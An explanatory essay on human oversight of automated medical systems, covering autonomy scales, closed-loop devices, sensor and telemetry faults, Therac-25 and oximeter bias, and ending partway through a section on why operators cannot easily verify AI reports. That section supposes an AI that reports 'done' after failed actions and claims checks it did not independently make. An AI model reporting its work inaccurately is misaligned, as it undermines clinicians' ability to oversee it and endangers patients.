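# Human oversight and manual override of automated systems in life-critical medicine, and the difficulty of verifying what an AI reports

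## Which automated systems act in life-critical care, and what does it mean to oversee them?

Human oversight of an automated system is deliberate monitoring by people who can intervene to reduce harm. In medicine, the practice is older than artificial intelligence. Ventilators, infusion pumps and dialysis machines have long run for hours with a nurse nearby but nobody operating the controls. Oversight has become a larger subject because software now does work that clinicians used to do, such as reading scans, drafting orders, setting doses and ranking patients for scarce services. In life-critical care, a wrong output can kill or permanently injure someone. Lawmakers and hospitals commonly respond by requiring a person to supervise the system, as the European Union's AI Act does for high-risk uses. The operator is the person responsible for the system while it is in use, and may be a nurse,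 a physician or, with an insulin pump, the patient.

### Four kinds of system

Some programs only advise clinicians. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of software that checks CT scans of the head for bleeding. It marks suspicious regions on the image, attaches a probability and flags urgent scans in the radiologist's queue. The radiologist interprets the scan, signs the report and is free to ignore the software, so the software's errors reach the patient through the radiologist. If it misses a bleed, the radiologist may be reassured and look less carefully, and repeated false alarms can lead a whole department to pay less attention to flags.

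Other programs prepare orders that a clinician approves rather than writes. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a chapter for leaders of academic medical centers, gives the example of "Chart with Art", a tool from the health-records company Epic. The tool can search a patient's data without prompting and fill in an order set, a bundle of tests, drugs and instructions usually ordered together for a given condition.

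A closed-loop device measures a bodily variable and automatically adjusts treatment in response. Automated insulin delivery for type 1 diabetes works this way. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such devices. Its *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) lists several others, including anesthesia machines that adjust the drug based on the patient's brain waves, ventilators that adjust oxygen based on pulse oximeter readings, and systems that change the infusion of fluids or drugs as blood pressure changes.

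Finally, an allocation system decides or recommends who receives a scarce resource, such as a bed, an organ or nursing time. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) examines a risk algorithm, based on the cost of care, that disadvantaged Black patients. Such a score uses spending as a stand-in for illness. If less money has been spent on one group of patients than on others who were equally sick, that group looks healthier than it is. No single patient's chart shows the error. Patients in the group are ranked too low, and those passed over may never learn that they were ranked.

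### The closed loop

The closed loop has four parts: a sensor, a control algorithm, an actuator (the component that delivers the treatment) and the patient.

```
             target glucose
                   |
                   v
 sensor --> control algorithm --> insulin pump --> patient
   ^                               (actuator)         |
   |                                                  |
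   +------------- change in glucose <-----------------+
```

In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin estimates glucose every few minutes. An algorithm compares the estimate with a target and computes a dose, and a pump delivers it. The patient's glucose changes, the sensor registers the change, and the cycle repeats.

Gaube and colleagues name two common types of algorithm. One is the proportional-integral-derivative controller, which in its textbook form sets the insulin rate u as

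u(t) = Kp · e(t) + Ki · ∫ e(s) ds + Kd · de/dt

where e is the measured glucose minus the target. The three constants set how strongly the pump responds to the present gap, to the gap accumulated so far, and to the speed at which the gap is changing. The other type, model predictive control, uses a mathematical model of the patient to forecast glucose under different possible doses. It delivers the first step of the best plan and recalculates at the next reading. In both cases the algorithm works from the sensor's estimate, which is all it has. If a sleeping patient rolls onto the sensor, the pressure can produce a falsely low reading, and the pump will then withhold insulin from someone who needs it.

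The patient belongs in the diagram because the manufacturer does not design the body's response. The FDA asks manufacturers to account for how that response varies between people and within one person, for example as a disease progresses, during the day, after a meal or alongside another drug. It also warns that while a clinician may base a change of treatment on a full assessment of the patient, a closed-loop device may rely on one measured variable.

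The insulin systems that Gaube and colleagues describe are hybrids. The pump adjusts the background supply of insulin without user input, including while the user sleeps, but the user must enter carbohydrates and start the larger mealtime doses. The user can also reject a suggested dose or switch the automation off. Either is a manual override, an action by which a person stops, replaces or reverses what an automated system is doing or recommending. A fallback mode, by contrast, is the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops automatic control.

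### Levels of autonomy

Liu and Liu propose a five-level scale for such systems in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (*Journal of Medical Internet Research*, November 2026).

| Level | Name | What the system does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A0 | Informational support | Presents information |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommends; a clinician decides and acts |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action and releases it once a person has approved that case |
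| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Acts within set limits, with no approval of the individual case |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manages care and adapts its actions, with no approval of the individual case |

Two boundaries on this scale matter most. The first, between A1 and A2, is what Liu and Liu call the action-enablement boundary, where the system starts to prepare actions that are ready to execute. A person must still agree before anything happens, but inattention has a greater effect. A physician who skims a recommendation at A1 still has to write the order and will see the drug and dose again, whereas at A2 a click may be enough. Liu and Liu therefore require the approval to be explicit, informed and specific to the case.

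The delegation boundary lies between A2 and A3. From A3 onward, the system acts without anyone approving the case at the time. People can still set limits in advance, watch for alarms and read the logs afterwards, but a patient may already have received the treatment before a clinician looks.

*A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* puts the critical step at the same place. On its scale of L0 to L5, safety and accountability requirements begin to intensify at L3, where the system moves from advice to delegated execution. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted a draft law in November 2026 that draws a similar distinction, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). Under the draft, an "assistive" system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A "directive"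 system acts under an approved written protocol before a provider reviews the case, and an "integrated autonomous" system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. The assistive class seems wide enough to include both a suggested diagnosis and a finished order that needs only a click, which Liu and Liu classify separately.

Their scale classifies a task together with an action, within the workflow where the hospital or patient uses the product, so one product can have several grades. When an insulin pump suggests a mealtime dose and waits for the user to confirm, it fits the description of A2. When it changes the background supply on its own at three in the morning, it is at A3 or above. The CT software only advises on the diagnosis, but if a hospital lets it reorder the queue by itself, setting the order in which radiologists see patients is a delegated action.

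The autonomy level also does not measure a system's influence, which Liu and Liu record separately. Allocation shows why this is needed. A ranking that a committee only "takes into account" is advisory on paper, but it may determine who gets the bed if the committee hardly ever departs from it. Liu and Liu also treat greater autonomy as optional, and a hospital may have good reason to stop at A1 or A2. Most have stopped there so far. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* describes current deployments of agentic clinical AI, meaning software that carries out several steps towards a goal, as still substantially supervised by people. But Utah has let an AI system renew prescriptions, and *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* reports agents that submit decisions on insurance coverage without anyone triggering them.

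### What oversight consists of

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe. It therefore requires an assigned role and training for that role, so a clinician who just happens to be present is not an overseer. A signature on every order does not by itself show that oversight reduced harm.

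The definition does not require that one person do everything. Gaube and colleagues separate at least three layers, which the CT software illustrates:

- Real-time oversight concerns the single case. A radiologist sees that the software has missed a bleed and corrects the report before anyone acts on it.
- Systemic oversight concerns patterns across cases. Senior radiologists and safety staff review alert rates, clusters of overrides and changes after a software update, perhaps weekly or monthly. They can have the model retrained or suspend its use.
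- Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. A hospital compliance officer or a regulator can demand corrections, restrict the product or withdraw its approval.

The layers of oversight catch different problems. A radiologist reading one scan cannot tell that the software misses more bleeds in one group of patients than in another, and the safety team's monthly figures arrive too late to help the patient being scanned. The layers also depend on each other. If radiologists correct errors without logging them, the safety team sees a system that appears to work. With an insulin pump, the person overseeing it in real time is usually the patient, and sometimes a parent or school nurse. Clinicians typically look for recurring patterns at a quarterly review, so for most of the time between reviews, the person with the least formal training oversees the pump.

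Overseers can reduce harm in three ways, which Gaube and colleagues rank from least to most demanding. In handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, as when a pump loses contact with its sensor and the patient goes back to dosing by hand. Error detection is harder because the system carries on as if nothing were wrong. The display may show normal glucose while the patient is shaking and sweating, and the patient has to suspect the display and check with a drop of blood. Synergy is the most demanding because the person and the system together should do better than either would alone. The person has to override wrong outputs and leave right ones in place. A nervous patient who keeps correcting a pump that was dosing properly would seem diligent if judged by the number of overrides, but those corrections add risk.

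### What an overseer needs

A person can be assigned to oversee an automated system and still have no real chance of preventing harm. In a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argue that a clinician's involvement is not enough. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarizes the four conditions they set. The clinician must know the system, have enough time to examine its output, have the authority to disagree with it, and be able in practice to intervene. Any one of these can be missing even when the other three are met. A junior doctor may see that a recommendation is wrong but need a senior colleague's permission to depart from it. A nurse may have full authority to stop an infusion but be two rooms away when it needs to be stopped.

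*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports a different list, taken from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power and epistemic access correspond roughly to the ability to intervene and to knowledge. Self-control and fitting intentions cover the state of the overseer, who may be exhausted or may have stopped caring about the task. The van de Sande list leaves this out. Faas and colleagues saw some sign of this problem in workshops outside medicine, where they gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this approach ineffective and frustrating.

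*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that the clinician must be able to proceed safely when the system is unavailable. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is hard to guarantee in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing about industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which tend to be the hardest. The operator must watch a process that usually runs well and take over when it fails, in unusual conditions and often quickly. But operators develop the skill to run the process by running it themselves, and automation takes away that practice.

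The FDA calls this loss of ability "skill degradation" and asks manufacturers of closed-loop devices to plan for it as the user's role shifts from active to passive. It also asks them to plan for loss of situational awareness, in which the user is no longer fully aware of the state of the patient or the device, and for automation bias and complacency. Automation bias is the tendency to believe an automated system's output without checking it. Complacency is monitoring a system less vigilantly because the user believes it is accurate. The two can occur separately. A nurse who looks at the display every ten minutes and accepts whatever it shows has automation bias without complacency. A complacent nurse might look only once an hour.

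For any of these systems, oversight of a case in progress has four steps: measure, report, judge and intervene. An instrument or record must capture the true state of the patient and the system. That information must reach a person in a form they can check. The person must recognize when something is wrong, and must then be able to change the outcome in time. Oversight fails if any step fails. If each step succeeded 95% of the time, given success at the steps before it, all four would succeed about 81% of the time.

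If an insulin pump delivers too much during the night, the sensor must register the falling glucose and an alarm must sound loudly enough to wake the patient. The patient, whose brain is short of glucose, must then connect the alarm with the sweating and confusion and decide that it is real. Suspending the pump stops further insulin but does not remove the dose already under the skin, so the patient must also eat sugar promptly.

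## When can sensors and telemetry be trusted?

A number on a medical display may be a measurement, an estimate or a command, and all three can look the same on the screen. A measurement is a reading of the quantity itself, such as the oxygen saturation of a blood sample in an analyzer. An estimate is based on a proxy, a different quantity that usually moves together with the one that matters. A command is what the system told a component to do, whether or not the component did it.

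Measurements and estimates differ only in degree. The FDA's 2023 closed-loop guidance defines a sensor as a combination of materials, electronics and algorithms that estimates the value of a bodily variable, so every reading involves some inference. How far a reading can be trusted depends on how many assumptions it rests on and whether they hold for the patient at that moment.

### A command displayed as a state

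The standard example of a misleading command signal comes from nuclear power. Early on March 28, 1979, water pumps stopped at unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system and a relief valve opened, as designed. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, control room instruments indicated that it was closed.

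The instrument was a light that was lit only while electric power reached the mechanism that opened the valve. When the light went out, the operators thought the valve had shut. The plant had installed the light after the same valve stuck open during startup testing, but the light still did not measure the valve's position. The Institution of Chemical Engineers lists the missing position indicator among the root causes of the accident and calls a "command to close" signal an inadequate proxy. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and the loss of cooling water severely damaged the reactor core.

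The operators had a temperature reading from the drain pipe below the valve. According to one procedure, 200°F there indicated an open valve, and the recorded temperature reached 285°F. But a slight leak had kept the pipe hot for some time, so the crew attributed the reading to leftover heat. They also relied on the water level in a tank connected to the reactor. A high level normally means that the whole system is full. That morning, steam forming in the reactor pushed water into the tank, so the level rose while the reactor was losing water. The level and the command signal were both misleading but seemed to confirm each other, and the operators concluded that they had too much water and cut back the emergency pumps.

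Medical devices also display commands. The FDA tells manufacturers to plan for cases where the amount delivered differs from the amount the algorithm set, such as when the pump has reached its maximum rate. An insulin pump's running total may record only what its motor did. If the tube has come loose from the skin, the total keeps rising while the insulin soaks into the patient's shirt.

### When the machine's own reading is the only one

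The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by the Canadian company AECL. It could treat patients with electrons or X-rays, and it produced the X-rays by firing a much more intense electron beam at a metal foil. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed a series of overdoses, including two that killed patients at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler.

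On March 21, 1986, the operator in Tyler typed "x" for X-ray by mistake and corrected it to "e" for electron so quickly that the software registered only part of the change. The machine moved its turntable to the position for electrons but kept the beam settings for X-rays. The screen showed the settings as "verified" and the beam as ready. It displayed what she had entered, and the software did not check whether the parts of the machine were set consistently.

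The operator turned the beam on. The machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and showed that it had delivered 6 of the 202 units she had requested. The manual did not explain the code. The machine often paused for trivial reasons, and the display showed an underdose, so she pressed the key to continue and the beam fired again. Later simulations indicated a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, instead of the 180 the physician had prescribed.

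Computing Cases' *System Safety* describes the instruments behind the low figure as two ion chambers on the turntable, each able to measure radiation only in the range expected from its own beam. The X-ray-strength beam saturated the chamber meant for electrons, so its reading no longer rose in proportion to the radiation. An FDA memorandum quoted in *The Operator Interface* noted that the program did not warn the operator when a chamber was saturated.

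The operator sat outside a shielded room and could see and hear the patient only through a video link and an intercom. That day the video display was unplugged and the intercom was broken. The patient felt a shock and then heat in his back, got up from the table, and pounded on the door.

The checks that followed did not reveal the overdose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, found the machine's calibration within specifications, but calibration tests a machine under normal conditions, and the fault had pushed this one far outside them. AECL's engineers ran tests for a day without reproducing the error, and one reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. The center put the machine back into service on April 7. Four days later it overdosed a second man. The intercom was working by then, so the operator heard a loud noise. She went in and found her patient moaning for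 help.

Hager took the machine out of service and worked with the operator until they could trigger the fault by editing the prescription fast enough. He first measured the dose at about 804 rads, then realized that his ion chamber had saturated and read too low, just as the machine's had. After he extended its range, he put the dose above 4,000 rads, and AECL later measured 25,000.

In December 1985, a woman treated with the Therac-25 at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped red mark on her hip that no reading explained. Staff X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes, and they did not. AECL, the manufacturer, wrote that the machine could not have caused the injury. It had also told the hospital that recent modifications improved safety by at least five orders of magnitude. The staff recorded the cause as unknown, giving more weight to the manufacturer's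 assurance than to good evidence from the patient's body.

Leveson and Turner contrast this with the Therac-20, an older model whose software contained the same error. On that machine, the error blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers. Separate hardware circuits monitored the beam and kept it from turning on, whatever the software had computed.

### Blood oxygen and its proxy

A proxy measurement can mislead even when every component works. Clinicians adjusting oxygen treatment want to know arterial oxygen saturation (SaO2), the share of hemoglobin in arterial blood that is carrying oxygen, but measuring it directly requires a blood sample. The FDA gives the example of a device that automatically delivers oxygen to newborns. Because continuous blood sampling may be impossible, the device uses SpO2, a pulse oximeter's estimate of SaO2 made through the skin.

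A pulse oximeter shines red light (660 nanometers) and infrared light (940 nanometers) through a finger. Hemoglobin without oxygen absorbs more of the red light. The device isolates the part of each signal that pulses with the heartbeat, because that part comes from arterial blood, and calculates a ratio:

R = (pulsing red / steady red) ÷ (pulsing infrared / steady infrared)

It then converts R into a percentage using a curve fitted to measurements from volunteers. A common textbook approximation is SpO2 = 110 − 25R. The ratio should cancel out whatever absorbs light steadily, including skin pigment, but in practice it does so incompletely. In experiments on live pigs, *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* found that pigment makes red-light absorption respond less to changes in saturation. As oxygen falls, R therefore rises less than it should and the displayed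 saturation stays too high, with the largest error when the patient is most ill.

Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five fingertip models in 903 patients in 24 English intensive care units. The National Health Service had given these models to people with covid-19 for use at home. Staff took each reading immediately before drawing arterial blood, which gave 11,018 pairs of oximeter and blood measurements. The researchers measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer, whereas many earlier studies had used race or ethnicity as a stand-in. At the same true saturation, the oximeters read on average 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin.

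Even a difference of that size can matter when a decision depends on a threshold. The home scheme told patients to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below. Martin and colleagues counted how often an oximeter read above 94% when the true saturation was 92% or lower. Depending on the oximeter model, this happened in 1.2% to 26.9% of cases for a patient with light skin and in 7.6% to 62.2% for a patient with dark skin. False alarms were rarer on darker skin.

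A simplified calculation shows why the effect is so large. Suppose a patient's true saturation is 92% and the oximeter's random error has a standard deviation of 2 points. With no bias, the reading exceeds 94% about 16% of the time. With an upward bias of 1.5 points, it exceeds 94% about 40% of the time. The root mean square error, the usual measure of accuracy, rises only from 2.0 to 2.5 points. A manufacturer who looked only at that measure would think the device was slightly worse, even though it missed more than twice as many cases.

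The current international standard relies on this measure. According to Martin and colleagues, the standard requires observations from only 10 people and sets no requirements on skin tone. The patients in their own study were critically ill, and poor circulation in the fingers can worsen the bias, so the figures may not apply to people at home. The team also did not test the oximeters that hospitals use at the bedside. Of two earlier large clinical studies, one found a greater bias on darker skin and the other found no effect, but both assessed skin tone subjectively.

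The error also carries over into anything computed from the reading. Sleep studies often use an oximeter to judge the severity of sleep apnea. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes research at Mass General Brigham in which oxygen-based scoring detected roughly 20% fewer of the breathing events visible in airflow for Black participants than for white participants. A physician who sees only the severity score cannot tell from it whether an oximeter contributed.

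The FDA has not yet finalized its new guidance on pulse oximeters. In January 2025 it issued a draft that, as Martin and colleagues describe it, recommends testing each oximeter on at least 150 people with a range of skin tones. The draft would still accept a 1.5-point difference in bias across a wide range of skin tones, which is at the upper end of what the English study found. The FDA marked the draft "Not for Implementation", and its *Pulse Oximeters* page states that the draft will replace guidance from 2013 once it is final. That may take a while, since Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency made the oximeter guidance a second-tier priority for fiscal year 2027, below documents on AI-enabled devices and surgical robots. In the meantime, the FDA tells people at home "Do not rely only on a pulse oximeter" and advises them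 to keep track of symptoms as well.

### Faults that a closed loop must expect

In its closed-loop guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to consider several ways a sensor can go wrong. Some are easier than others for a person watching the display to notice.

Delay is the most predictable sensor error. Every sensor takes some time to register a change, and the delay matters when the variable moves quickly. If a patient's glucose is falling by 2 milligrams per deciliter each minute and the sensor lags by 10 minutes, it will display 80, which is normal, when the true value is 60, which is low enough to require sugar. An algorithm can compensate if its designers know the lag, but it has little data to work with if the sensor rarely updates.

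Drift is a slow change in calibration, so no single reading looks wrong and the trend looks smooth. A closed loop makes drift harder to see because the algorithm holds the *reading* at the target, and the better it does this, the more reassuring the display looks. If the target is 110 and the sensor reads 40 too low, the display shows a steady 110 while the patient is at 150.

An artifact is a signal that does not come from the variable a sensor is meant to measure. Movement can disturb an oximeter, and electrical surgical tools can disturb the brain-wave readings that some anesthesia systems use to set the dose. The FDA distinguishes brief artifacts from persistent ones. A brief artifact often looks like a spike, which software can filter out and a nurse can recognize, but a persistent one may look like a real change in the patient.

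Sensors can also lose accuracy at the extremes of their range. The guidance gives the example of pulse oximeters at low saturations, and the Therac-25's ion chambers failed at the high end of their range. This is a problem for oversight because alarms are meant for severely ill patients, and manufacturers test mostly on people who are well or moderately ill.

Missing data is the easiest fault to detect if the device reports it. Some sensors measure the quality of their own signal and withhold a reading when it is poor. The FDA asks how that information reaches the control algorithm and how the algorithm responds. A blank display prompts someone to check the patient. If the device repeats the last good value instead, a disconnected patient appears stable. After detecting a fault, a device may switch to a backup sensor or enter a fallback mode. Whether this is safe depends on how well someone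 can take over.

Accurate readings can still hide a patient's decline. The FDA warns in its guidance that a closed-loop device may keep a variable steady by changing the treatment, so the usual alarm never sounds. For example, a ventilator might hold a patient's saturation at 95% by raising the oxygen supply from 30% to 70% overnight. The saturation display would show nothing unusual, but the higher oxygen setting would indicate that the patient was getting worse. The FDA therefore recommends displaying current and past treatment as well, with alarms where necessary.

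### The FreeStyle Libre 3 recall

On November 24, 2025, Abbott Diabetes Care warned customers that sensors from certain lots of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus, which people with diabetes wear on the skin, gave falsely low glucose readings. FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* notice warns that over an extended period such readings could lead people to eat too many carbohydrates or to skip or delay insulin. The FDA published an early alert on December 2, 2025. As of January 7, 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem. On February 4, 2026, the FDA announced that the recall was Class I, the most serious category.

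The figures count reports associated with the fault, so some of the injuries may have had other causes. Calculating a rate would also require the number of people who wore affected sensors. Abbott's handheld readers, phone apps and other Libre sensors were not affected. The company asked users to check their serial numbers, stop using affected sensors and request free replacements.

A user might have noticed thirst, frequent urination or fatigue, which high glucose can cause and which don't fit a low reading. They might also have eaten sugar to treat the supposed low and seen the displayed value barely change. But the symptoms of high glucose develop slowly and have many other causes. The absence of shakiness or sweating is also weak evidence that a low reading is wrong, because some people with long-standing diabetes no longer feel their lows. The device's instructions recommend looking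 at trends and several readings in a row, which helps catch a single bad value but helps much less when a sensor reads low for hours.

A blood glucose meter was the reliable check on the sensor. The FDA notice advises people to use one when sensor readings do not match their symptoms or expectations. The company's handheld reader has a built-in meter, but people who used only the phone app needed a separate one. The product is meant to replace blood glucose testing for most treatment decisions, so people had bought it to avoid the check that could have exposed its error. The advice also works least well for people whose false readings seemed plausible, because it relies on them to suspect a problem.

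When a glucose sensor controls an insulin pump, the user no longer decides whether to act on each reading. Someone who sees a low value on a phone but feels fine may do a finger-prick test before eating. A pump that receives the same value withholds insulin within minutes, even if the reading is falsely low because a sleeping patient is pressing on the sensor, and the true level then rises further. A falsely high reading is usually more dangerous in the short term, because the pump delivers insulin that the patient does not need. The amount of insulin delivered is a useful clue to either error. For example, if a pump has given far less than usual and the display still shows low glucose, the patient has reason to test.

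The FDA's closed-loop guidance anticipated part of this problem. The agency noted that a sensor accurate enough for use on its own may be inadequate within a closed loop, and that a manufacturer building an existing sensor into a loop should examine recalls and malfunction reports for that sensor. The pump's maker therefore depends on another company's reporting. The maker can design for the error rates it knows about, but these do not include errors from a bad lot produced after approval.

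### Telemetry that fails silently or that someone alters

Telemetry carries measurements from a patient or device to a distant display, clinician or program, and this transmission can fail even when the measurement is correct. The FDA lists both communication failure and cybersecurity among the hazards of closed-loop devices.

An FDA recall notice on Philips's software for mobile cardiac telemetry describes a failure of this kind. Patients wear a heart monitor at home, and technicians review the abnormal rhythms it detects and notify the physician. Between July 2022 and July 2024, a configuration error kept some high-risk events from reaching the technicians. The notice lists 109 injuries and two deaths. The monitors had recorded and sent the rhythms, but to the physician, the lack of a notification looked the same as a normal heart rhythm.

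When a system reports only exceptions, silence can mean either that nothing happened or that a report failed to arrive. A physician can tell which only if something else shows that the channel is working, such as a regular signal from the device or a test event that must arrive at the other end. A monitoring center can also compare the number of events received with the number that technicians reviewed. This comparison would expose a routing error, provided the counts did not come from the software that does the routing.

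Deliberate alteration is harder to detect because a false value can look plausible. In January 2025 the FDA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned hospitals about the Contec CMS8000, a bedside monitor also sold as the Epsimed MN-120. They had found weaknesses that could let an unauthorized person control the monitor remotely, and it also sent patient data outside the hospital when connected to the internet. The FDA knew of no resulting injuries at the time. It advised hospitals to stop using any of the monitors that depended on remote monitoring, and to disconnect the others from their networks and use them only at the bedside.

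Disconnecting a monitor from the network removes the threat of outside attack but also prevents remote viewing, so a ward that relied on a central station must send nurses to the rooms. Tamper-evident records reveal only changes made after a value was recorded. To catch a value that was false from the start, someone has to compare it with the patient or with an instrument on a separate data path.

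### Voting and shared failures

Engineers often guard against a bad sensor by installing three and accepting the value on which at least two agree. If each sensor fails with probability p, and the failures are independent, the chance that two or more fail together is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

With p = 1%, this is 0.0298%, or about 0.03%. Three ordinary sensors appear to be more than 30 times as reliable as one.

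The result depends heavily on the sensors failing independently. Suppose that a tenth of each sensor's failures are shared, because of a common power supply, a software error or a bad production lot. A shared failure, also called a common-cause failure, disables all three sensors at once, with a probability of 0.1 × 1% = 0.1%. Each sensor still fails on its own 0.9% of the time, which adds about 0.024%. The total is about 0.12%, four times the earlier figure. Adding more sensors of the same kind would hardly help, because the total cannot fall below 0.1%.

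| Arrangement | Chance of a wrong result |
| --- | --- |
| One sensor | 1% |
| Two out of three, all failures independent | about 0.03% |
| Two out of three, a tenth of failures shared | about 0.12% |

In medicine the shared portion can be much larger than a tenth. Three pulse oximeters on the fingers of one patient with dark skin will tend to err in the same direction, so voting among them will not correct the error. Three glucose sensors from one defective lot may do the same. Voting can even reject a correct reading when two faulty sensors outvote the third. The FDA accepts additional sensors as redundancy but asks manufacturers to examine each for the same list of faults. Sensors that work on different principles offer better protection. A blood sample does not depend on light passing through skin, and the Therac-20's protective circuits did not depend on its software.

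The same reasoning applies when an AI system and a clinician both interpret a patient's data. A hospital may count them as two checks. Suppose that each misjudges 5% of cases, independently of the other. Both would then be wrong in only 0.25% of cases. But if they read the same feed, the feed is wrong 1% of the time and neither can tell, the figure is

1% + (99% × 0.25%) ≈ 1.25%

This is five times as high, and most of it comes from the feed. Better training for the clinician or a better model would reduce only the rest. Agreement between the clinician and the model shows that the data support the conclusion, but it is no evidence that the data are true. Automation bias also makes it optimistic to assume that the two judgments are independent. An AI's statement that it has checked the data adds nothing if the check used the same feed.

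Unlike software that receives only the feed, a clinician at the bedside can examine the patient. A nurse can check an oximeter reading by moving the sensor to another finger, or by using evidence that did not pass through the sensor, such as blue lips, a pulse felt by hand or a blood sample. A clinician watching 40 patients from a remote monitoring center has much less access to such evidence and may need to call the ward. The operator in Tyler was a few steps from her patient, but with the video and intercom out of use she had only the machine's display.

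## Why can an operator often not verify what an AI reports?

An AI system's report usually makes several claims that need different checks. Suppose a program that prepares orders on a hospital ward displays this message: "I reviewed the full chart. The patient has a urinary infection and no drug allergies. Guidelines recommend nitrofurantoin. Confidence 92%." The statements about the infection and allergies are claims about the patient. The statement about guidelines is a claim about the outside world. The statements about the chart review and confidence are self-reports, which are claims a system makes about its own actions, inputs, reasons, confidence or use of resources.

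To check a system's claim independently, an operator needs evidence that has not passed through that system. An operator can get this evidence in seconds for some claims, but for others it arrives after the decision or requires an experiment that nobody can run at a bedside.

| Claim | What would check it | Cost | Available before the decision? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient: "There is a bleed on this scan" | A second reader or a later scan | Minutes of a specialist's time, or another procedure | Sometimes |
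| Patient: "Sepsis is developing" | Blood cultures and the course of the illness | Days of waiting | Rarely |
| Outside world: "A trial supports this drug" | The published trial | Seconds to find it, longer to read it | Usually, except in emergencies |
| Itself: "I read all 60 notes" | A log kept by separate software | Seconds, if the log exists | Only if the operator can open the log |
| Itself: "I chose this because of the low blood pressure" | Repeated runs with the blood pressure changed | An experiment | Almost never |
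| Itself: "I am 90% confident" | Outcomes of many earlier cases with the same stated confidence | Months of record-keeping | Only if someone has already done the work |

Claims about the outside world are the easiest to check because the evidence already exists and the system did not produce it. When an AI cites a paper for such a claim, the operator still has to check that the paper exists and that it supports the claim. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) describes a chemistry course for future health professionals in which students make these two checks separately. The second takes more work because someone has to read the paper.

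### How much the word "done" is worth

Reports about actions are often very short. Suppose a system sends referrals to a clinic and displays "done" after each one. The hospital knows that 90% of referrals go through. When a referral has gone through, the system displays "done" 99% of the time. When it has failed, the system still displays "done" 90% of the time, perhaps because the word only means that the program ran the command. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a referral went through, given the message:

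P(sent | "done") = (0.90 × 0.99) ÷ (0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.90) = 0.891 ÷ 0.981 ≈ 0.91

Of 1,000 referrals, 900 go through and 100 fail, and the system displays "done" for 891 of the successes and 90 of the failures. Seeing "done" therefore raises the probability that a referral went through only from 90% to about 91%, and an operator who relies on the message misses 90 of the 100 failures.

The value of the message depends on the ratio between the two rates, 99% to 90%, which is only 1.1. If the system displayed "done" for 5% of failures instead of 90%, the message would raise the probability to 99.4%. Asking again hardly helps. Repeats from the same system are not independent evidence, and even if they were, it would take 26 of them to reach 99%. Checking the clinic's own list once would raise the probability more than all 26, if that list is right 95% of the time for both successes and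 failures.

A missing "done" message is much more informative. Without it, the probability that the referral went through falls to about 47%, so staff should follow up every such case.

To do this calculation, the hospital needs to know how often the system displays "done" after a failure. It can find those failures only by checking the results independently, which the message seemed to make unnecessary.

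### Ground truth that comes late or never

An operator often cannot check an AI's claim about a patient because the ground truth, meaning the patient's actual condition, becomes known too late to help. Blood cultures usually take a day or more to grow, while a doctor who suspects sepsis has to start antibiotics within hours. Sometimes the operator never learns the ground truth, because the patient goes to another hospital or recovers from an illness that nobody identified.

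Experts may also disagree about the correct answer. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses software that classifies plasma cells in bone marrow samples. A diagnosis of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, depends partly on whether abnormal plasma cells make up at least 10% of the marrow. Pathologists disagree about borderline cells often enough to change some diagnoses. If one pathologist counts 52 plasma cells among 500 and another counts 47, their results are 10.4% and 9.4%, on opposite sides of the threshold.

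When panel members disagree about how to label a cell, developers may settle it by majority vote, which removes from the data the fact that the cell was borderline. A program that scores 94% against these labels agrees with the panel's majority 94% of the time, but it may be right about the disease more or less often than that.

The output can also omit the program's uncertainty. In Gitau's example, a program assigns a cell a 52% probability of being a plasma cell and 48% of being an earlier type of B cell, but displays only "plasma cell". The percentage would be useful if the program were calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the cells it rates as 70% likely to be plasma cells turn out to be plasma cells. An operator can't judge calibration from a single error, because even a calibrated program is wrong in about one in ten predictions made with 90% confidence.

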